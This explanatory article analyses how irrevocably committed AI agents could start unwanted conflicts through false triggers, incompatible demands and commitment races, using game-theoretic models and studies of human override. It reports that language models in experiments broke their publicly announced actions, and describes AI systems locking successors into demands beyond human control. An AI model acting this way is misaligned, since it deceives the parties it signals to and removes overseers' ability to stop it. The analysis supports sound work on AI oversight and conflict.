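# Conflict from irrevocably committed AI agents through error and misperception

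## What it means for an AI agent to be irrevocably committed

An AI agent is irrevocably committed when it will carry out a stated policy once some condition is met, and neither the agent nor its principal (the person, firm or state it acts for) can cancel the policy in time. The policy may be a threat, such as retaliation for an attack, or a demand, such as a refusal to take less than 60% of a disputed resource. Game theorists have studied commitments like these among people and governments since the 1950s, largely because threats and demands are more credible when the party making them cannot back down. But an agent that cannot back down will also act when it has misread events, when another party is irrevocably committed to an incompatible demand, or when an accident has started a fight that nobody wants.

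Suppose two neighbouring states each put an automated agent in charge of defending the national power grid. Each government announces that its agent will black out a city in the other state if that state breaks into its grid's control network. Both governments expect never to carry out the threat, but each gives up the means to withdraw it at short notice so that nobody takes it for a bluff. Then a faulty relay floods one of the control networks with malformed traffic, which the detector there classifies as an intrusion. The first agent blacks out a city across the border. The second agent's detector correctly registers an attack, and the second agent blacks out a city in return.

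### Threats, triggers and bluffs

*Credible commitments*, a text on deterrence, defines a threat as a pledge to harm an opponent who acts against one's wishes. The trigger is the condition that sets off the threatened action once the agent judges it met, here an intrusion. Execution is carrying out that action, here the blackout. The first agent acted on a false trigger, meaning it judged that the condition was met when it was not. The opposite error, a missed trigger, would have left a real intrusion unanswered. Credibility is the probability that the target assigns to execution if it does what the threat forbids. *Credible commitments* also notes that threats leave their makers worse off when they fail to influence the opponent. With false triggers, makers can be worse off even when the opponent complies, because the threat is executed anyway.

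Commitments come in degrees. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, counts an actor as committed if reneging would be impossible or would carry significant costs. These costs are the commitment's revocation cost. An irrevocable commitment is the limiting case, in which the actor cannot renege no matter what it is willing to give up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States might reassure its rivals, similarly distinguishes costly signals, which change or reveal incentives, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make an option difficult or impossible to take.

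A party might want to be at the far end of that scale because commitment can make its threats credible. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a threat of mutual harm can be useful even though the threatener has no reason to carry it out, before or after the event. A bluffer relies on the target failing to work this out, and backs down when tested. A committed party has arranged matters so that it will go through with the act. The two can look alike until they are tested, so the target has to be able to see the commitment. Otherwise, in Schelling's phrase, it is "a needless surrender of flexibility". But a bluffer has one advantage when faced with a false reading, because it stalls and the error has time to come to light.

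### The game of chicken

The game of chicken is the standard model of how binding oneself can be an advantage. Two drivers, A and B, approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. The table lists A's payoff first in each cell, and the numbers are arbitrary except for their ranking.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
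| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

If A goes straight and B swerves, neither driver would gain by changing course alone, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The table doesn't determine which of these outcomes will occur. But if A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, early enough for B to see, only the bottom row is left. B can then swerve for −1 or go straight for −1000, so B swerves, and A gets +1 because it gave up its own option to swerve.

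Schelling made the same point with a driver who speeds up until stopping is impossible. The other side then knows that it has what Schelling, borrowing from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to prevent the collision. His bargaining example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, and who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. At $16,001 the house would cost the buyer $21,001, more than it is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) reports that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited that book with first pointing out the importance of being able to make firm commitments.

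All this depends on B still being able to steer. If B has thrown out its steering wheel at the same moment, both drivers get −1000. Suppose A thinks B is already bound with probability *p*, expects an unbound B to see the commitment and yield, and expects two unbound drivers both to swerve. Binding then gives A an expected payoff of (1 − *p*) − 1000*p*, and staying free gives −*p*, so binding is better only if *p* is below one in a thousand. Schelling illustrated the same danger with two parties bargaining by letter. An offer binds its author on signature but reaches the other side only later, so both may sign offers that make a sale impossible.

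Unlike the commitment of a driver in Chicken who has thrown away the wheel and will go straight whatever the other driver does, a deterrent threat is conditional: it promises harm only if the target crosses a line. An agent committed to such a threat needs a way to detect whether the line has been crossed, and that detection can fail. Schelling wrote that "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment," and added that no threat is too large to deter so long as the target believes it, since nobody will have to carry it out. Both statements assume that only the target's conduct can trigger the threat. If the detector is imperfect, the threat will sometimes be carried out however well the target behaves, so its size matters a good deal.

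His advice on making threats believable adds to the difficulty. Others may doubt a threatener who keeps discretion, so he recommends tying the trigger to visible acts, such as carrying weapons rather than using them, or being near a crime rather than committing it. These acts are easy to verify, but an innocent party can easily set off the trigger.

### How an AI agent could be bound

The oldest commitment device is delegation. A principal can send an agent whose instructions are visibly hard to change and then, as Schelling suggested, stay too far away for a further message to arrive in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes an AI version in which a system deploys subagents bound to instructions that the other side can audit. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a taxonomy of such devices, points out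 that a delegate as complex and opaque as its principal is no easier to trust, and that binding the delegate must itself be credible.

Publishing an agent's code removes part of that opacity. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote the programs. A program can make its behaviour depend on the other's code, and its author cannot back out later because the program is itself the move. The earliest designs relied on an exact match between the two programs, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls brittle. Code is also less informative when it runs a large neural network, because nobody can tell how the network will behave just by reading it. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency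 had not yet found practical applications.

A self-executing contract is a program on a shared ledger, such as a blockchain, that releases a payment or starts some other action when its conditions register as met. In the house buyer's bet, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A program that nobody can amend removes this flaw, because the seller has no one to approach. A contract that only forfeits a deposit still has a finite revocation cost, the deposit itself, which a party facing catastrophe would pay.

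Automatic launch systems connect sensors to weapons with little or no human decision in between. The usual example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system for nuclear retaliation. These systems work well as commitments because they are simple enough for an outsider to understand. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that crude mechanisms work well for destructive threats but poorly for complicated cooperative contracts. Verifying what an opaque agent intends takes work from the other side, and the target of extortion has little reason to help prove that the threat is real. A crude device needs no such help. But someone has to write its trigger in advance, for an environment they may understand poorly, and the device cannot adjust to unforeseen events, so it is poor at telling an attack from something that resembles one.

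Whether anyone can bind present language models in these ways is disputed. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models departed from their publicly announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-4-Maverick broke 10.2% of its announcements in one game and 98.6% in another. The models were free to deviate and faced no penalty for doing so, so these results are evidence against relying on a model's word, but much weaker evidence against devices that remove the choice.

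### Three routes to a conflict nobody wants

Even a genuine commitment can end in breakdown, meaning an outcome that every party likes less than some available agreement. A false trigger is one way this can happen, as in the power-grid case.

Two sides can make incompatible commitments without either misreading the other's conduct. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each can verify the other's move only after a delay. Both lock in that demand, and no settlement can satisfy a total of 120%. Both sides may also rush to commit because they hope to win by being first, a dynamic known as a commitment race.

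The remaining route to conflict is an accident that triggers a threat no one can then stop. Schelling identified a stage, after a threat has failed but before it is carried out, when the threat no longer serves a purpose and both sides would like to undo it. He thought they might still fail to do so, because different ways of undoing it favour different parties. If the commitment is irrevocable, they cannot even try. Suppose two patrol vessels collide and one crew opens fire in panic. The trigger on the other side has been met, and the detector registers it correctly. The system lacks an override channel, a means for an authorised person or body to stop execution after the trigger has registered.

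Private information makes these problems worse. Resolve is the amount of loss a party will accept in a conflict before it concedes, and each side knows its own resolve better than its rival's. An ambiguous sensor reading looks more like an attack if the rival might be willing to accept the losses an attack would bring. Not knowing its rival's resolve, a party may bind itself to a demand that the rival would rather fight than accept, which can produce stalemate even when only one side has committed. After an accident, each government has to guess whether the other wants to stop.

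Hammond and colleagues discuss several of these dangers under the heading of rigidity and mistaken commitments. They accept that threats can deter socially harmful behaviour, but making them through AI agents takes the human out of the loop, and they give the example of a false positive in a nuclear submarine's warning system. Irresponsible actors could also make mistaken or disproportionate threats. In a network of agents, commitments triggered by a few could cascade through the rest. Putting the human back in the loop is difficult because, they note, such commitments "may only be credible to the extent that a human cannot intervene". This creates an incentive to delegate more. An override that would let a human stop a falsely triggered threat also gives the target a reason to doubt that the threat will be carried out.

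It is unclear how strong that conflict is. The target is concerned with how likely a human is to step in, and this can be low even when humans have the power to do so. Hammond and colleagues cite an automated US missile defence system that shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute in which they could have overridden the system, but they chose to trust it. The remedies Hammond and colleagues propose include keeping humans in the loop where stakes are high and designing commitments that the parties can renegotiate. The second remedy is close to an escape clause, which suspends a commitment under conditions stated in advance.

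### What kinds of evidence there are

No one has documented an AI agent starting a major conflict through an irrevocable threat, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models derive results from stated assumptions, such as the one-in-a-thousand threshold in the game of chicken, but they cannot establish a real detector's error rate or whether real parties reason as the model assumes. Laboratory experiments show how people behave when commitments bind and signals are noisy, though usually for small stakes. Survey experiments can measure whether people think they would believe an automated threat, but the respondents are not in the crisis they are asked about.

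*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises with language models as the decision-makers. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation and went beyond them 70% of the time at middle levels. These results are direct evidence about the gap between what a model signals and what it does, but they come from 21 games in which the model was free to depart from its signals, so they cannot show what an agent bound to its signals would have done.

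Historical cases, especially nuclear false alarms, involve real stakes, but they are few. They may also understate the danger, because they come from a world in which no such alarm has yet led to nuclear war. Incidents and measured error rates from automated systems in use help quantify false triggers, though operators can intervene in many of these systems. The record of hotlines and override channels can show whether people manage to stop a process once they try, but it is much less informative about how much credibility a party loses by keeping the ability to stop.

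## Theory of false triggers: when a binding threat costs more than it deters

A false trigger does direct harm and also weakens the threat, because a target has less reason to comply if compliance does not keep it safe.

### The target's choice

In the power-grid example, the target is a neighbouring government deciding whether to break into the grid's control network. Let *g* be its gain from a break-in and *D* the damage it would suffer from a blackout. The agent detects a break-in with probability *h*, its detection rate. With probability *a*, its false-trigger rate, it blacks out a city although nobody has broken in. A government that breaks in expects *g* − *hD*, and one that stays out expects −*aD*. It therefore complies only if

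(*h* − *a*)*D* ≥ *g*.

A one-point rise in the false-trigger rate weakens deterrence as much as a one-point fall in the detection rate. This result comes from economic research on courts. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, credit it to Png (1986) and give the example of a $50 fine that half of offenders pay. The fine deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from the offence. If courts also fine 10% of innocent people, an innocent person pays $5 on average, and the fine deters only those who would gain less than $20.

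This loss is tiny for an agent that seldom errs. With *h* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.001, false triggers remove about a thousandth of the deterrent. The loss could be much greater in a crisis. If *h* is still 0.9 but the neighbour thinks an agent on high alert has a 30% chance of striking it by mistake, false triggers remove a third of the deterrent.

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that the result holds for mistakes about the act but not for mistakes about identity. Taking a faulty relay for a break-in is a mistake about the act. Blaming the neighbour for a break-in by a third country's hackers is a mistake about identity. The neighbour runs that second risk whether or not it breaks in itself, so the risk does not affect its decision. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the real culprit goes free. In their example, this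 cuts an offender's chance of a rightful conviction from 50% to 40%, which brings the threshold back to $20.

Errors can also make a target more careful. Lando points out that a driver who distrusts the speed camera may slow down to be safe. A neighbouring state might likewise keep its spies well away from anything connected to the grid. This only works if keeping away lowers the risk, which it doesn't do when the error comes from a faulty relay.

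### The threatener's choice

Let *p*₀ be the yearly chance of a break-in if the threatening government does not bind itself, and *p*₁ the chance if it does. A break-in costs that government *L*. Execution costs it *K*, including whatever the neighbour does in reply. Commitment saves (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* a year in break-ins that no longer happen. In return, the agent executes the threat with probability *h* in a year with a break-in and *a* in a year without one. Commitment pays only if

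(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *K*[*p*₁*h* + (1 − *p*₁)*a*].

Suppose the threat cuts the chance of a break-in from 10% to 1%, a break-in costs 200, carrying out the threat costs 1,000 and the detection rate is 0.9. The left side is then 18 and the right side is 9 + 990*a*, so commitment breaks even when the false-trigger rate *a* is about 0.9% a year.

| False-trigger rate per year | Net gain from commitment per year | Chance of a false execution in 50 years without a break-in |
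|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 8.0 | 5% |
| 0.9% | 0.1 | 36% |
| 2% | −10.8 | 64% |

Even if the agent never triggers falsely, half the benefit is lost because it still has to strike after break-ins that the threat fails to deter. At a false-trigger rate of 0.1% a year, commitment appears worthwhile, despite a one-in-twenty chance of blacking out an innocent city within 50 years. Whether a government should accept that risk depends on whether the blackout is correctly valued at 1,000. The inequality also leaves out the harm to the target. If that harm is another 1,000 and is included, commitment only breaks even when there are no false triggers.

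Larger threats need detectors with fewer false triggers. If a threat ten times as costly to execute cut the chance of a break-in to 0.1%, the highest tolerable false-trigger rate would fall from 0.9% to about 0.1%.

The answer also depends on *p*₀, the chance of a break-in under the policy the government would otherwise choose, such as bluffing. If a bluff already holds that chance to 3%, commitment saves only 4 a year and costs at least 9. If the target cannot see the commitment, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the government carries out its threats without gaining any deterrence. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability, warns that automated retaliation is hard to demonstrate before a crisis because it exists in software.

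A government would also struggle to measure its false-trigger rate. After ten years without a false trigger, the rate could still be as high as 26% a year at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.9% would take about 330 years without one. Running many copies of the agent, or testing it on simulated traffic, shortens the wait, but only if the tests resemble what the agent will meet. A government that expected a rate of 0.1% and got 2% would lose 10.8 a year, and it could not withdraw the commitment if it were irrevocable.

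### Why successful threats make most alarms false

The better a threat deters, the less an alarm proves. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

*p*₁*h* / [*p*₁*h* + (1 − *p*₁)*a*].

Suppose an agent detects 90% of break-ins and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of years without one. If the yearly chance of a break-in is 1%, then over 100,000 years the agent detects 900 of 1,000 break-ins and raises 99 false alarms, so about 90% of its alarms are genuine. If the threat deters so well that this chance falls to 0.01%, the agent detects 9 of 10 break-ins and raises about 100 false alarms. Only about 8% of its alarms are then genuine, even though the detector hasn't changed.

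An agent that could still back down would use this information when the alarm sounded. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a model of retaliation for cyberattacks, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) derive the rule it would follow. The agent retaliates only if the benefit of hitting a guilty party is larger than the extra loss from hitting an innocent one, multiplied by the probability that the suspect is innocent. If the benefit is a quarter of that extra loss, the agent must be more than 75% sure the suspect is guilty. It would strike if it were 90% sure and hold back if it were 8% sure, while an irrevocably committed agent would strike in both cases.

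The case for commitment is that the target can also work out that a defender with discretion will dismiss the alarm. The threat then stops deterring, and attacks become more common until alarms are believable again. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, a defender that needs to be 50% sure before it acts ends up facing an attack a quarter of the time, because at that frequency an alarm is as likely to be real as false.

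After the first alarm, a real attack usually keeps producing evidence, such as a city without power, while a faulty relay produces only a brief burst of odd traffic. If the means of retaliation would survive the attack, a defender can wait for that evidence and still punish the attacker, so doubting the first alarm weakens deterrence only a little. The argument for binding the agent to retaliate at the first alarm is strongest when an attack could destroy the means of retaliation, but mistaken retaliation is also likely to do the most harm in those cases.

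### Where to set the alarm

Most detectors produce a score, and the designer chooses how high it must be to count as a trigger. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also more innocent events. Kaplow, writing on how much evidence courts should require, contrasts that choice with medical treatment, where the trade-off between false positives and false negatives concerns only what happens after the decision. A deterrent's threshold also affects how many attacks occur.

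Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models four allied states that vote on whether to retaliate. Each member is more likely to vote for retaliation if an attack has occurred than if it has not. Aambø ranks voting rules by the chance of retaliation after an attack minus the chance of retaliation without one. This difference, known as Youden's J, is *h* − *a*, the quantity that multiplies *D* in the target's inequality. The best rule required two votes out of four. Averaged over 13 invented sets of member reliabilities, it led to retaliation after 92% of attacks and in 12% of cases without one. Aambø concludes that such a coalition's deterrence would be quite credible in most situations.

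But the threshold that frightens the target most can be a bad choice for the threatener. In Aambø's most favourable case, each member votes for retaliation 85% of the time after an attack and 5% of the time otherwise. The table applies the threatener's inequality to that case, using the power-grid figures and assuming one vote a year and a 1% chance of attack under either rule.

| Votes needed | *h* | *a* | *h* − *a* | Net gain from commitment per year |
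|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 0.97 | −5.8 |
| 3 of 4 | 89.0% | 0.05% | 0.89 | 8.6 |

Youden's J gives equal weight to the rates of missed attacks and false triggers, but years without an attack are far more common than years with one, so the threatener should give more weight to false triggers. The stricter rule catches fewer attacks, which may tempt the target to attack. The rule would still be worthwhile unless this temptation raised the yearly chance of attack above about 1.8%.

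These figures assume that members err independently, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely, since allies share intelligence and influence one another. If all four members relied on the same satellite feed and made the same mistakes, the false-trigger rate would be 5% no matter how many votes were required. The same problem arises for an AI agent that consults several detectors trained on similar data.

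### Cartels that punish when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which every trigger is false and everyone knows it. The firms have agreed to restrict output to keep prices high. They can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger level, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

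If the terms are right, no firm ever cheats. A low price therefore always means weak demand, and every firm can work that out. They must start the price war all the same, because if they let a low price pass, cheating would become profitable. Write *m* for a firm's expected profit per period while the cartel holds, *c* for its profit under competition, β for the weight it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, *F* for the chance per period that weak demand sets off the trigger, and *T* for the number of periods from a trigger to the return of the cartel. The firm's expected total profit is

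*c*/(1 − β) + (*m* − *c*)/[1 − β + (β − βᵀ)*F*].

The first term is what a firm would earn if the firms always competed. The second is its gain from the cartel, which shrinks as false triggers become more frequent or punishments longer. In Green and Porter's illustration, the trigger has a 2.5% chance of going off in any week and each price war lasts ten weeks. Firms that never cheat therefore have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in one. The figures are close to Porter's estimates for American railways in the 1880s, which Green and Porter regard as presumptive evidence that the railways' cartel worked this way.

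In the model, firms should respond even to an alarm they know is false if ignoring it would destroy the incentive to comply. A cartel is otherwise much safer than an irrevocable AI agent. A price war ends on schedule and costs some profit, so firms can afford one a year. It also needs no binding device, since each firm's best move is to compete once the others do. And all the firms see the same price, so they agree on when a punishment has started and why. With an AI agent, the neighbour whose city goes dark because of a faulty relay has not seen the relay, so the blackout looks like an unprovoked attack.

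*green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a blog post on cartel models, quotes the economist Pearce as saying that imposing milder punishments on weaker evidence generally loses efficiency, because a wider trigger distinguishes good behaviour from bad less accurately. That favours rare and severe punishment, which is tolerable in a cartel because the worst available punishment is a price war.

### Not knowing who attacked

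Baliga and colleagues add the possibility that the defender blames the wrong party. In their model, one of several potential attackers may get a chance to strike, and the defender sees only a signal of whether an attack took place and who was responsible. They cite a 1998 case in which the United States discovered intrusions into its military networks while preparing for possible military action in Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

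An attacker in the model compares its gain with a sum over all the signals the defender might see. For each signal, it subtracts the probability of that signal when nobody attacks from the probability after its own attack, then multiplies the difference by the chance that the signal leads to retaliation. This is the target's inequality with *h* − *a* calculated separately for each signal. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, partly because a defender that trusts its alarms is more willing to act on them.

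Better detection can backfire, however. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Then it learns to detect those too, but they look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough to punish apparent Saudi attacks, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so Iran becomes less sure about apparent Israeli attacks too. Eventually it never retaliates, and both rivals attack at every opportunity. An agent bound to Iran's original rule would have kept deterring both rivals as well as before, but it would also have struck Saudi Arabia after a third of Israeli attacks.

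Their other example has one attacker, North Korea, and a defender, the United States, which discovers a snippet of code that only North Koreans use. When an attack seems to come from North Korean servers but lacks the snippet, the US now suspects a false alarm and retaliates less, so the probability of an attack rises from a quarter to a third. The US would do better by committing in advance to retaliate just often enough to deter North Korea altogether. Under that commitment, it would strike North Korea by mistake about one time in six without knowing about the snippet, but only about one time in twelve if it knew about the snippet, because certain retaliation after the clear signal would provide most of the deterrence. Better information can therefore reduce a committed defender's mistakes, provided the defender gets it before fixing its rule for retaliation.

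Baliga and colleagues also study which doctrine a defender should choose if it can commit in advance. Under the best doctrine, no attacker attacks more often than without commitment, and each faces more retaliation after at least one signal. But the defender may retaliate less after other signals. In their example, a strong signal appears half the time after an attack and a sixth of the time otherwise, while an ambiguous one appears a third of the time in either case. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. Under the best doctrine, it retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the ambiguous one. Because *h* − *a* is zero for the ambiguous signal, retaliating after it would produce mistakes without deterring anyone.

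This is the best theoretical argument for binding an agent despite false triggers, because it shows that a well-designed commitment can restrain an agent as well as compel it to act. However, the designer has to know the error rates and the attackers' likely gains before writing the rule, which is a demanding requirement. The model also ends when the defender retaliates, so it leaves out any counterattack after a mistaken retaliation.

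*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a state commit to how it will signal its resolve while staying free to fight or back down. Automating this would be less dangerous than automating a binding threat. An algorithm could assess the state's resolve and then take costly visible steps, such as using up ammunition without hurting anyone. In the model, the usual alternative of attaching a penalty to backing down deters well if the penalty is large enough, but it can cause more wars by locking in defenders who would rather concede. The model does not include false triggers. A false trigger in such a system would waste some ammunition, although a nervous rival might misread the display.

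### Many agents and chains of retaliation

Small error rates add up when there are many committed agents. If 100 agents each have a 0.1% chance of a false trigger a year and err independently, the chance that at least one errs is about 10% a year and more than 99% over 50 years. If all 100 run the same software and always err together, the chance of any error stays at 0.1% a year, but an error makes all 100 carry out their threats at once. The average number of threats carried out by mistake is the same in both cases. Shared errors are worse if damage grows faster than the number of threats carried out, as it would if 100 cities lost power on one night and could not lend each other generators or repair crews.

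If a state's neighbour also has a committed agent, the state's chance of being attacked cannot fall below that agent's false-trigger rate, because threats don't deter malfunctions. Retaliation can also set off more retaliation. Suppose each agent detects 90% of strikes and answers each one it detects with another strike. One false trigger then leads to an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten strikes. If the agents detected 99% of strikes, the average would be 100. A higher detection rate therefore makes the threat more credible but also prolongs any fighting that starts by mistake.

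If each strike provokes an average of *r* further strikes and *r* is below 1, one false trigger leads to 1/(1 − *r*) strikes on average. If *r* is 1 or more, the average is limited only by the agents running out of weapons or targets. Alliances can push *r* past 1 even when each member is fairly cautious. For example, if three allied agents each have a 50% chance of answering a strike on any one of them, *r* is 1.5.

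In their conclusion, Baliga and colleagues suggest chains of strikes as a subject for future work. A state attacked by one rival might blame another and strike it, and the innocent rival might then hit back, spreading the conflict. But if the innocent rival cannot tell who struck it, it may do nothing, which would stop the chain. An agent bound to strike the most likely suspect, however weak the evidence, would remove that restraint. People who could intervene between strikes would shorten the chain. In the two-state example, stopping half of the replies would reduce the average from ten strikes to fewer than two.

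## Theory of incompatible commitments: two parties who each lock in a demand

Even with perfect detectors, two committed agents could fight if their demands are incompatible. Schelling described this danger informally as the risk of taking an immovable position that the other side cannot accept. Crawford (1982) modeled it formally in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*.

### Crawford's model of breakdown

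Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) gives a slightly simplified version. Two players divide a pie of size 1. They first announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each player gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over. If they add up to more, each player either sticks to its demand or pays its revocation cost and accepts what the other's demand leaves for it. If both stick, both get nothing.

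The players don't know their revocation costs when they make their demands. Dutta's example is the Indian anti-corruption campaign of 2011, in which the activist Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands over a bill. Nobody could tell at first which side the public would take. Hazare attracted enormous support and could no longer retreat without losing credibility with his supporters. The government had less to lose by retreating, and it backed down.

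In the simplest case, the revocation cost is either zero or more than the whole pie is worth, and a player with the high cost is in effect irrevocably committed. Each player independently has the high cost with probability *q*. For any *q* strictly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players make incompatible demands, and with probability *q*² neither will back down. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown.

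The reason is clearest when both costs become public before the players decide whether to stick to their demands. Suppose one player would get a share *s* in a peaceful settlement but demands almost everything instead. If its revocation cost turns out to be zero, it can still accept *s* and loses nothing. If it turns out to be stuck, it gets almost everything when the other player is free to retreat, which has probability 1 − *q*, and nothing otherwise. Overreaching therefore raises its expected share whenever 1 − *q* is larger than *s*. In any settlement at least one player gets half or less, so when *q* is below one half, someone always has a reason to overreach, even if both players are rational and misread nothing.

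### Cheap commitments that usually work

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, removed the later choice between sticking and accepting. In their model, a negotiator can pay a small cost *c* to attempt a binding commitment. The negotiator cannot back down if the attempt succeeds, but stays flexible if it fails.

Most of the results rest on iterated strict dominance. This method deletes any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then repeats the step on the strategies that remain. It requires the negotiators to be rational and to know this about each other, but not to guess each other's moves correctly. If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes survive. In two of them one side takes the entire surplus, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds with a probability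 *q* below 1, only one outcome survives, in which the two sides end up in conflict with probability *q*². Similar results hold when commitment is free, if one also deletes strategies that are sometimes worse than an alternative and never better.

A game with only two actions, much cruder than their model, shows how this can happen. Each side either tries to claim the whole pie, which reduces its payoff by *c*, or stays flexible. Two flexible sides split the pie equally, a committed side takes everything from a flexible one, and two committed sides get nothing.

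If the other side stays flexible, trying raises a side's expected share from 1/2 to *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, a gain of *q*/2 before the cost. If the other side tries, a flexible side gets half when that attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, or (1 − *q*)/2 on average. A side that tries as well gets everything when only its own attempt succeeds and half when both fail, so it expects *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²/2 before the cost. The difference is *q*(1 − *q*)/2. This is the smaller of the two gains, so trying is the better choice against either action whenever

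*c* < *q*(1 − *q*)/2.

With *q* at 0.9 the threshold is 0.045. The table shows one side's expected payoff when an attempt costs 0.01.

| | Other side stays flexible | Other side tries |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Try** | 0.94 | 0.085 |

Both sides try to lock in a demand, so they end up in conflict 81% of the time, and each expects 0.085 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both stayed flexible. They can foresee this and still have no reason to act differently, because a side that holds back while the other claims everything keeps only 0.05 and therefore has almost nothing to lose by risking conflict.

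If commitments never fail, however, a side that is sure the other will take everything does better to stay flexible and save the cost. The game is again chicken, with one equilibrium in which the first side wins, one in which the second wins, and one in which both choose at random. In the last, each side tries to commit with probability 1 − 2*c*, which is 98% at a cost of 0.01, so the two collide 96% of the time. More reliable commitment devices therefore give a side more reason to yield if it expects the other to try, but they make conflict more likely if both try. At a cost of 0.01, once *q* is above about 98%, whether trying is best depends on what the other side does.

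### How far the result depends on its assumptions

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lists the conditions behind the 2008 result: commitments are irreversible, negotiators can attempt them only before the talks, attempts cost little, and attempts sometimes fail. When the parties instead take turns making offers and their commitments lapse after every round, they agree immediately. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) shows that commitments that decay at random lead to a war of attrition. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) cites work by Li suggesting that the inefficiency may depend on whether a party chooses its demand and its commitment together or one after the other.

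Dutta's more basic objection is that in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model an attempt is equally likely to succeed whether it demands 60% or everything, so nobody gains by asking for less. If parties choose whether to back down, a bigger demand makes it harder for the other side to concede. Suppose backing down costs a party the equivalent of 20% of the total. It would accept the 40% left by a demand for 60%, but it would prefer no deal to the 10% left by a demand for 90%. Dutta finds that this effect can eliminate breakdown when the cost of backing down can take any value in a range and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding. It does so if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high ones are likely enough. In a later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta again makes commitment depend on the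 demand, and bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately.

This is reassuring for politicians who fear embarrassment, but it does little for irrevocable AI agents, because code that nobody can amend is just as binding when it demands 90% as when it demands 60%. Such code fits the case in which the revocation cost is either zero or prohibitive, and Dutta finds that breakdown is always possible in that case.

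People may behave better than the theory predicts. In the laboratory, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025, *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*) found that people who could bind themselves mostly committed to demands close to an even split.

### Locking in 60% before the other side can check

The clash in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 60% example depends on the delay before either AI can verify the other's move. If verification were instant, the slower AI would see that its rival had locked in 60% and would settle for 40%, avoiding a fight. With the delay, the slower AI can lock in its own demand before learning that its rival has already done so.

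Suppose each AI plans to lock in at a random moment over 100 hours, but will give up the plan if it sees that the other has gone first. If verifying the other's commitment takes one hour, both lock in about 2% of the time. A ten-hour delay raises this to 19%, and a fifty-hour delay to 75%. But each AI has a reason to act early rather than at random, since the first to lock in gets 60% and the second gets 40%. If both act within the first hour, even a one-hour delay guarantees that both lock in. Faster verification therefore helps only if it is fast relative to how quickly the AIs can commit.

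Whether an AI gains by locking in depends on the probability *p* it assigns to the other having already locked in unseen. If two flexible AIs would split the resource equally, locking in yields 0.6(1 − *p*) on average and staying flexible yields 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.4*p*, so locking in is better only if *p* is below 20%. An AI that expected a collision would yield and take the remaining 40%. Conflict over demands like these therefore requires at least one of the AIs to misjudge the other or take a gamble that goes wrong, whereas in the game over the whole resource both sides press on even when they know the other will too.

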